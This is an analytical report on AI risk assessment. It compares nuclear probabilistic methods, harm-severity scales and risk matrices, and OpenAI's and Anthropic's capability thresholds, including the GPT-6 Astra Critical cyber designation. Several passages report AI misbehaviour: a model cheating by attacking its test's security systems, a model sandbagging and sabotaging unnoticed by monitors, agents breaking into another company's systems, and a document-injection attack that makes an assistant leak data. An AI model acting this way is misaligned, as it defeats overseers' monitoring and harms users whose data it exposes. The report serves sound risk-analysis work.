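Power reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have involved severe core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. That is 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, three times the 1975 central estimate and half its upper bound. The table gives the chance of at least three accidents at different underlying frequencies, assuming independent accidents and a constant frequency.

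| Core melts per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the customary figure) | 0.02 | about 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (the central estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 3 in 10,000 (the upper bound) | 6 | 94% |

The record is strong evidence against a figure of one in a million, but three events are too few to determine whether the true figure is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000.

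The result also depends on which events are counted. Counting melted reactors rather than accidents gives five events instead of three, but one tsunami caused three of the five. Including partial fuel melts at some older gas-cooled reactors would raise the total. Chernobyl had a design that the study did not cover. Without it, there were two accidents in perhaps 16,000 reactor-years at water-cooled reactors of the types Rasmussen's team studied. The central estimate gives a 19% chance of at least that many. If Science Applications had been right and the true frequency were 12 times lower, the chance would be about 1 in 500. Even this comparison mixes countries and decades, and regulators required many safety improvements after 1979.

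Fukushima also exposed a weakness in the study's reasoning about external events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's team had treated tidal waves as a negligible risk because coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves expected. The wave at Fukushima was larger than the plant's designers had expected, and it flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. The team had studied American plants, so the accident doesn't directly refute its estimate. But the team's argument assumed that the design standard was right, and the same assumption was wrong in Japan.

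None of this tests the far end of the curve, because checking a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year would take many thousands of times more operating experience than the industry has.

### How far the method carries over to AI

Rasmussen's team could estimate a pump's failure rate because many similar pumps do the same job under similar conditions. An AI model's refusals have no comparable failure rate, because whether they work depends on who is trying to get around them and which tricks that person knows. Evidence on harm directly linked to AI systems is also scarce, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes their risk models hard to validate.

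Reactors change slowly. Even so, the Reactor Safety Study warned against multiplying its result by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because newer plants would differ from the two it had studied. AI companies release new models within months and change the safeguards on existing ones. A year of safe operation of an AI model is therefore weaker evidence about the next model than a year of safe operation of a reactor is about that reactor's next year.

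Most importantly, the study left sabotage out of its probabilities because the team knew of no convincing way to estimate it. For accidents, the team could multiply the probabilities of a large release, bad weather and a crowded area downwind, since these were roughly independent. Very deadly accidents were rare largely because all three had to coincide. An attacker can choose the target and the moment, and switch to another route if a safeguard blocks the first. Deliberate misuse of AI therefore breaks the assumption of independence that kept the study's worst outcomes improbable. That assumption is more reasonable for unintended harm, although a model that worked against its developer would break it too.

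A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so the team could also shorten its list of pathways by concentrating on ways the fuel could melt. Serious harms from AI models do not all depend on a single physical event. The study's addendum cautions that event trees might not reduce the number of sequences as effectively for other technologies.

Those who favor using the method for AI reply that the nuclear industry also started with sparse data and expert judgement, and the history supports them. Wellock reports that a 1957 estimate of about one major accident in a million reactor-years came from a poll of experts. In the 1960s, one contractor estimated one in 500, while another method gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. When Rasmussen's team began, the government adviser Stephen Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study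 till we really know how?" When the study appeared, commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none had melted down.

The study team improved on earlier guesses largely by dividing each system into parts with a record of failure. An AI modeller who divides an attack into ten steps and asks experts about each one has the parts but not the records. Records of past attacks can supply some of the missing data for steps such as breaking into a company network. For the other steps, the modeller may only have replaced one guess with several. The exercise can still help find weak points. A plant operator who doubted the figure of four in a million for the paired valves still had good reason to test them every month.

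The analogy is weaker when regulators want a limit on total risk. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan offer nuclear power as one model for AI, but note that no other sector shares all of advanced AI's key features. They report that US operators must demonstrate a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. No single reactor will run long enough to prove that it meets this limit, so the regulator has to rely on a calculation, which it can check against component records. It can also inspect the plant. A regulator setting the same kind of limit for an AI model today would have far fewer records to check, and for many steps would have to accept or reject the experts' judgement.

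## Grading AI risks by the size of the harm

AI risk assessors lack the kind of failure records kept for equipment such as pumps, but they may still be able to judge the size and likelihood of a harm to within a factor of ten or a hundred. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for such rough judgements, with six levels of harm and nine of likelihood. A matrix converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9, which assessors can use to compare very different dangers. However, the matrix can rank a small risk above one a thousand times larger, and the harm scale does not measure damage to rights or democracy.

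### Six levels of harm

The harm severity levels (HSL) have these lower limits:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | The 9/11 attacks |
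| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | A third world war |

Other rows describe conflict, economic damage, environmental damage and social disruption in words. Environmental damage, for example, runs from a chemical spill in a local water supply to the collapse of the global ecosystem.

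The death figures come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The figures start at 21. Multiplying by 34 gives 714, then by 55 gives 39,270, by 89 about 3.5 million, and by 144 about 503 million. The bands therefore widen from a factor of 20 at HSL-1 to a factor of more than 140 at HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this accelerating progression because harm from AI can cascade from a local incident to a global one. That is a good reason to extend the scale to very large harms, but a weaker one for making the upper bands so wide that an event with 4 million deaths and one with 400 million are both "extreme".

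The team then converted deaths into other units. At most levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage or to 300 people out of work. Three entries break this pattern, and two are probably misprints. The damage for HSL-4 should be $400 billion, and the job losses for HSL-5 should be about a billion people. The third entry is the damage for HSL-6, listed as $400 trillion where the pattern implies $5,000 trillion. The HSL-4 figure could change how a loss is graded, because $100 billion of damage is HSL-4 in the printed table but would be HSL-3 under the pattern.

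The conversion rates are also value judgements. An assessor who uses them treats 6,000 long-term job losses as equivalent to 20 deaths, and many people would consider one of the two worse.

### Nine levels of likelihood

The top likelihood level, LL-8, runs from a 1 in 10 chance to certainty. Each level below it is ten times less likely, down to LL-1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. LL-0 covers chances of 1 in a trillion or less, including provably impossible events. No level covers chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

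A likelihood level gives the chance that harm of a stated severity will happen within a chosen period, such as one year or five. A longer period can raise the level. A constant 3% chance per year is LL-7, but over five years it comes to 14%, which is LL-8.

Wisakanto and colleagues provide everyday examples to help assessors choose a level, such as a natural pregnancy with triplets for LL-5. Some of the examples are wrong. They list rolling a double six three times in a row under LL-6, but its probability is 1 in 46,656, which is two levels lower. They also seem to have swapped two poker hands, a straight flush and four of a kind. The workbook containing the scales was still an early test version, but the errors still support a limitation the team acknowledges, which is that people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart.

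### From hazards to a probability

The assessor starts with a taxonomy whose first three parts describe the AI system's features. Capabilities are things it can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is expertise in a dangerous field, such as the weaknesses of computer networks. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access. A fourth part lists where harm could occur, from individuals to the biosphere.

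The assessor imagines each feature at the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed and asks what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor can then look at combinations of features. A system with strong reasoning, extensive cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a network might plan an attack that would be impossible without all three.

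The assessor also considers whether harm could come from a system's competence or its incompetence. A competent system might help someone manipulate information during an emergency, while an incompetent one might misjudge conditions at a nuclear plant it helps to run. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence. These harms are also harder to find by testing, because a standard test checks whether a system can do a task, and a dangerous system may do it very well.

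Next, the assessor traces pathways forward from the system's features and backward from possible harms, using event trees and fault trees. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a doctored document in the files that an AI assistant searches. The assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions hidden in it and forwards confidential data to an outsider. The workbook also lists ways harm can grow along a pathway. For instance, if many hospitals adopt the same biased diagnostic model, the same group of patients will be worse off at all of them.

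This method can produce many pathways. Murray and colleagues, who prefer to model a few representative scenarios in numerical detail, call the choice among them "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail on each pathway in return for wider coverage, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. An assessor short of time can use one of the workbook's shallower settings, which cover broad groups of features and leave out interactions.

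To estimate likelihood, the assessor uses the product rule for pathways. The paper gives a simplified version with three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse)

The middle term applies only to misuse. For a system that fails through incompetence, the assessor would need a different term, such as the chance that an operator relies on a wrong answer.

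Test results can help estimate the probability of individual steps in a pathway. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that figure as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembles real use. For example, a determined attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one.

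Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that several people assess a system independently. If their estimates differ widely, the assessors compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against underestimation, but it makes the final figure deliberately pessimistic, so it should not be read as the team's best guess.

### One risk through the scale

Suppose an assessor is grading the risk that a criminal group uses an AI model to black out a region in winter. The numbers in this example are invented. She expects that such a blackout would cause about 100 deaths and $3 billion of damage, both of which are in HSL-2. For the coming year, she estimates a 0.5 chance that the model has the necessary capability, a 0.06 chance that someone misuses it this way if it does, and a 0.05 chance that the misuse causes a blackout of that size. The product is 0.0015,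 or about 1 in 670, which is in LL-6.

She then looks up the risk level in the matrix:

| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
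| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

HSL-2 and LL-6 give a risk level of 4.

Now suppose she raises the chance of misuse by one band, from LL-7 to LL-8. If the new figure is 0.6, the whole scenario has a probability of 1.5%, which is LL-7, and the risk level rises to 5. If the new figure is 0.12, which is also in LL-8, the scenario has a probability of only 0.3% and the risk level stays at 4.

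She therefore needs to keep the numbers behind the bands. If she had recorded only that the three factors were in LL-8, LL-7 and LL-7, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and the risk level could be 2, 3 or 4.

A change in severity can matter just as much. If she expects the blackout to coincide with a cold spell and kill 1,000 people, the harm is HSL-3 and the risk level is 5. The steps in the matrix are uneven. For a harm that is at least 10% likely, moving from HSL-2 to HSL-3 raises the risk level from 5 to 7, but for an HSL-1 harm, moving from LL-7 to LL-8 leaves the risk level unchanged.

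### How a matrix can mislead

Many industries use risk matrices, and the EU Code accepts them as a format for risk estimates. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out their mathematical faults in an article called *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Three invented risks show both faults in the matrix above:

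| Risk | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Expected deaths | Cell | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 200 | HSL-3, LL-8 | 7 |
| B | 4 million | 1 in 8,000 | 500 | HSL-5, LL-5 | 6 |
| C | 400 million | 1 in 2,000 | 200,000 | HSL-5, LL-5 | 6 |

B and C fall in the same cell, although C has 400 times as many expected deaths. A has the highest risk level of the three but the fewest expected deaths, so a regulator who worked down the list by risk level would deal with A before C, which is a thousand times larger.

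People who worry about AI catastrophes usually want to give extra weight to the largest disasters, which should put C even further ahead of A than expected deaths do. A defender of the matrix could reasonably argue that expected deaths are the wrong measure, and that A deserves attention first because it is likely to happen soon.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as they probably are for many AI risks.

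At the top of the scale, the matrix assigns level 9 to both a 1% chance of 500 million deaths and a 90% chance that everyone dies. This doesn't matter if the rule is simply to stop at level 9, but it makes it harder for an assessor to tell whether a safeguard has helped.

The workbook's report card can also understate risk. For each group of features, it shows the highest risk level of any scenario, which keeps milder scenarios from diluting the worst one but ignores how moderate scenarios add up. Suppose ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 300 chance of an HSL-3 harm. Each has a risk level of 5, so the report card shows 5, but the chance that at least one happens is about 3.3%, which would be level 6. The workbook also counts the scenarios in each cell, and a careful reader could spot the accumulation there.

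### Why the bands are so wide

Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands mainly because there are no statistics for events that have never happened. A figure as precise as 0.37% would imply knowledge that nobody has. Wide bands also save work, since the width of the band replaces a separate error estimate for each judgement. Two assessors who cannot agree on an exact probability may also agree on a power of ten.

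They add that for the largest harms, a precise probability may not affect the decision. An event that would kill 500 million people has 50,000 expected deaths at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 500 at 1 in a million, and they would say either figure justifies taking the risk seriously. This is convincing when deciding whether to investigate a danger, but less so when a company must decide whether to delay a product for a year, because a hundredfold difference in expected deaths could reasonably change the answer.

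Wide bands also hide improvement. A developer can cut the probability of a harm from 1 in 110 to 1 in 900, making it about eight times less likely, without changing the risk level. The assessor can easily address this by reporting her best estimate and its range next to the band. She is already expected to record her reasoning, assumptions and evidence in the workbook, so she could add these numbers there.

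Choosing a different band cannot fix a poor estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that different teams may not reproduce each other's results, that examples in the tables may limit what assessors imagine, and that nobody can properly validate estimates of rare events. They also warn that poorly aligned incentives could seriously degrade the results. An assessor whose employer wants to release a product has a reason to choose the lower of two adjacent bands.

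### Other scales of harm

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, suggest a scale with more even steps. Its first two bands are 0–10 and 11–100 deaths, and they mention a range up to 10 million. If each later band were also ten times the size of the one before, the scale would need seven bands to reach 10 million. It would separate 50 deaths from 500, which are both HSL-2, and would put 50,000 deaths two bands below 2 million, which are both HSL-4. A drawback is that its lowest band groups incidents with no deaths with those that kill ten people.

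Raman and colleagues also want separate scales for particular sectors, and they think the severity of a loss depends on where it occurs. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. A single scale in dollars would give the damage the same severity level in both countries.

For an operational example, they point to the harm taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed the framework behind it to make records of AI harm comparable. CSET counts a harm as AI harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so researchers can use it to count past incidents and to study future risks.

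MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents on a scale built on the CSET taxonomy. A language model uses the reports to assign each incident a level in each of 13 categories, with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One incident can be negligible for physical harm and severe for financial loss. Separate ratings keep information that a single overall level would lose, but they leave the reader to decide which category matters more. An earlier version had ten categories, including human rights.

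Legislators have mostly set a single threshold for harm instead of a graded scale. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI also defines severe harm by casualties and dollars.

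On the six-level scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, 50 deaths, 100 deaths and $1 billion all fall in HSL-2, the second-lowest level. California calls harm of this size catastrophic, but the scale labels it "tragic" and reserves "catastrophic" for 500 million deaths. The statutes also count serious injuries, which the scale does not include.

A single threshold is easier to enforce than a scale, because a court only has to decide whether a case meets it. But it treats an incident with 60 deaths like one with 6 million. California's law also doesn't specify a probability, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and a company and a regulator could disagree by several likelihood levels about what that means. Because the law counts harm from a single incident, it leaves out damage that builds up over thousands of small ones.

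### Harms without a body count

Some harms score very low on all of these scales. Suppose a government uses an AI system to check welfare claims, and the system wrongly cuts off 30,000 people for three months. At $700 a month each, they lose $63 million, which is HSL-1, the same level as a large theft. If the government later repays them, the measured loss shrinks further. The figure doesn't include the homes that families lost in the meantime or the lack of a fair hearing.

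Harm to elections is even harder to grade. If AI-generated propaganda shifts a close national vote and nobody finds out, there are no deaths, insured losses or riots. The six-level scale measures social disruption by visible disorder, such as protests or martial law, so undetected manipulation that succeeded would score lower than a failed attempt that caused unrest. Wisakanto and colleagues give "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" as an example of an HSL-5 harm, but their definitions have no row for rights or political freedom, so an assessor can't tell whether a given level of oppression is HSL-4 or HSL-5.

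CSET calls such harms intangible, meaning that nobody can observe them directly or that they have no material effect. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) cautions that the boundary between tangible and intangible effects is harder to draw than it looks. It also notes that without reporting rules, companies have little incentive to acknowledge harm publicly. This is a problem for any scale that depends on reports. In the MIT tracker, for example, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so a hidden violation of rights and a harmless event can get the same rating.

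Proxies can help with some of these harms. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes between groups, and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a sign of little disparity. If an AI system approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7 and the disparity needs attention. They add that the test means little unless it also covers people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. The ratio measures unfairness but not the size of the harm, since it would be the same for a small credit union with 200 applicants and a national bank with 2 million. An assessor would also need to record how many people were affected and what they lost.

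The Berkeley proposals are less exact about persuasion and job losses. One sample threshold refers to misinformation whose reach grows by "x%", with x unspecified. Another refers to the loss of a "substantial number of jobs" that leaves large groups with no means to live. Raman and colleagues argue that governments should set such limits with the communities most at risk, since companies and the public may tolerate different amounts of harm.

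Numerical methods in general have trouble with damage that accumulates. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so it misses effects such as the gradual displacement of workers. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their step-by-step models work for labour-market disruption. Raman and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on probabilistic risk assessment alone may overlook dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. An assessor can make this less likely by reporting harms to rights and democracy separately, in words, and stating how many people are affected, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone. If the assessor converted these harms into dollars, the resulting severity level would mostly reflect the conversion rate.

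## Capability levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading AI companies start by testing what a model can do, and they tie safeguards to the result. This is easier than using a harm scale, which requires an assessor to imagine damage that may never have happened. OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, and Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons called CB-1 and CB-2. The companies consider probability later, when they judge whether their safeguards have made severe harm unlikely enough. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It published much evidence about the model's abilities but no estimate of the probability of harm.

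### The risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The second version, from April 2025, still appears to be in force. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way, but no replacement seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses the framework's High and Critical levels.

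The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. On the six-level scale in the previous section, a few thousand deaths would be HSL-3, and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be HSL-4. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies.

A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI tests for in every major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

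- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible pathway leads to harm above the threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

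"Plausible" is the only one of OpenAI's criteria that concerns likelihood, and it is easy to meet. OpenAI has to describe a pathway but doesn't have to estimate its probability, so a pathway with a one in ten chance and one with a one in a million chance could both qualify.

Three categories currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not meet the criteria. Propaganda that slowly changes what a country believes would be unlikely to meet the last criterion, however much damage it did. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, which it studies but tracks less closely. One reason is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. A danger can therefore leave the main list because it is hard to test,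 even if it is very large.

### High and Critical

High capabilities significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm. Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In outline, the levels are:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
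| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

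Some of these definitions contain part of a pathway as well as a capability. The High level for biology specifies an attacker (a novice), a product (a known threat) and a baseline (the tools of 2021). The fixed baseline affects how large a new model's contribution appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of completing the hardest step with 2021 tools, 25% with rival models already on sale, and 28% with a new model. The new model adds 23 percentage points compared with 2021 tools, but only 3 compared with its rivals. If rival models were the baseline, companies could use the same comparison to excuse every later release.

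OpenAI weakens this protection elsewhere in the framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A model that OpenAI rates High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company or someone could steal it. For all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version didn't specify those controls, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of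 its models reached Critical.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests with thresholds it sets in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement about whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

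A separate assessment covers safeguards. Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, and gather evidence on how well those safeguards work. For misuse, the evidence might include how often testers get past the model's refusals and how quickly the company closes a new loophole. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

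Here the company does consider likelihood, but the framework does not quantify "sufficiently". Two members of the group could agree that the safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and still disagree about whether that is enough, and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance.

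The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI discusses probability more directly in a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian law and to serve as its public summary under the EU Code. The framework states that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does not include the estimates. It also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release.

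Severe harm in the governance framework includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. Yet the governance framework's top cyber tier is worded almost the same as the Critical level. Criminals could do a billion dollars of damage with a much weaker model than either describes, for instance by attacking hospitals that haven't updated their software. OpenAI could say that a model able to break into many hardened systems might cause a loss of either size, but if the company had worked back from the harm to the capability needed to cause it, the lower harm threshold would probably have produced a lower capability threshold.

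### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

The wording "cannot rule out" fits how the tests work. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that some tests can help show that a model is below a level, but passing them doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a Critical ability. It uses a test that 99% of models with the ability would pass, along with 40% of models without it. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 0.4%, and the company can rule the ability out. If the model passes, the chance rises only to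 38%. The company then can't rule the ability out but doesn't have good evidence of it, so it needs a harder test.

Before it had the answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and started to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training. OpenAI reported that, as of 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads and its largest planned training run were still paused. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

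On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical. The table combines evidence from *Path to Astra* with a score for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

| Test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws | 100%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
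| 20 recent serious flaws in V8, a browser component | Took control far more often than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws | Covers one piece of software |
| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | Ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file | Covers one browser |
| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Went from an ordinary user account to full control | Attacker must already have access to the machine |

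This is strong evidence that Astra can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. The Critical definition requires more than this, either attacks on "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention or new strategies carried out from start to finish. OpenAI had to generalise from a browser and an operating system to many systems. It also called two of the tests "expert-led", so it is unclear how much the experts helped, though they may only have chosen the targets. Generalising was a judgement, but a reasonable one, since wrongly rating Astra High could have done much more harm than wrongly rating it Critical.

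OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm. In one, malicious people use Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws or to attack hardened targets. In the other, Astra takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI described only the start of each pathway and left out the later steps that an outsider would need to estimate the total risk. It gave no probability for either pathway and stated only that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

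It did publish some percentages that could inform individual steps. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker with ten independent tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. The attacker would then face other obstacles, including filters that watch for misuse. A risk model would need the rate at which those filters fail on requests that Astra has already failed to refuse.

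To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A result of zero is more reassuring when more tests are run. Zero in 100, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. A model may also behave differently outside a simulation.

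OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of bad behaviour. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. However, multiplying a low chance of misbehaviour by a low chance that the monitors miss it could understate the risk, because a model that misbehaves might also try to hide it.

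OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. The Indian Express reported that the general version would review code for security but refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration exploit. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses.

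It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The company released a Critical model without first publishing the update it had expected to make. It also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the designation, although the framework requires a halt until the company has specified Critical-level controls. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart and that these were the controls, but outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

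### Precautionary classification

A company classifies a model at a capability level as a precaution when it applies that level's safeguards without proof that the model has reached it. OpenAI writes that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. The practice shifts the burden of proof, because doubt leads to more protection. It also gives staff less reason to delay an awkward test, since leaving an assessment unfinished no longer results in weaker safeguards.

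Any such rule implies a probability threshold. Suppose extra safeguards would cost a company €20 million in delays and lost sales, and would prevent €500 million of expected harm to other people if the model has the dangerous ability. If both sums count equally, the safeguards are worth their cost when the chance that the model has the ability is above 4%. A company that waits until the ability is more likely than not will act too late in most such cases, while one that adds safeguards whenever there is any doubt will restrict many harmless models. An outsider who saw enough of a company's decisions could estimate its threshold, even if the company never wrote it down.

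Precaution makes the labels harder to interpret. A High rating can mean either that testers demonstrated the ability or that they could not rule it out, so a forecaster who treated every High rating as proof of the ability would overestimate how fast capabilities were advancing. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by announcing its doubt and the designation separately.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

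Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Both statements can be true because a threshold like CB-2 sets conditions on who receives the help, how much difference the help makes, and what they can produce with it. For example, a state laboratory might already know how to make an established chemical weapon. A model that let its chemists solve a production problem in two weeks instead of six months would significantly help a well-resourced attacker. But if the model couldn't help them develop a weapon unlike existing ones, it would not meet the novelty condition.

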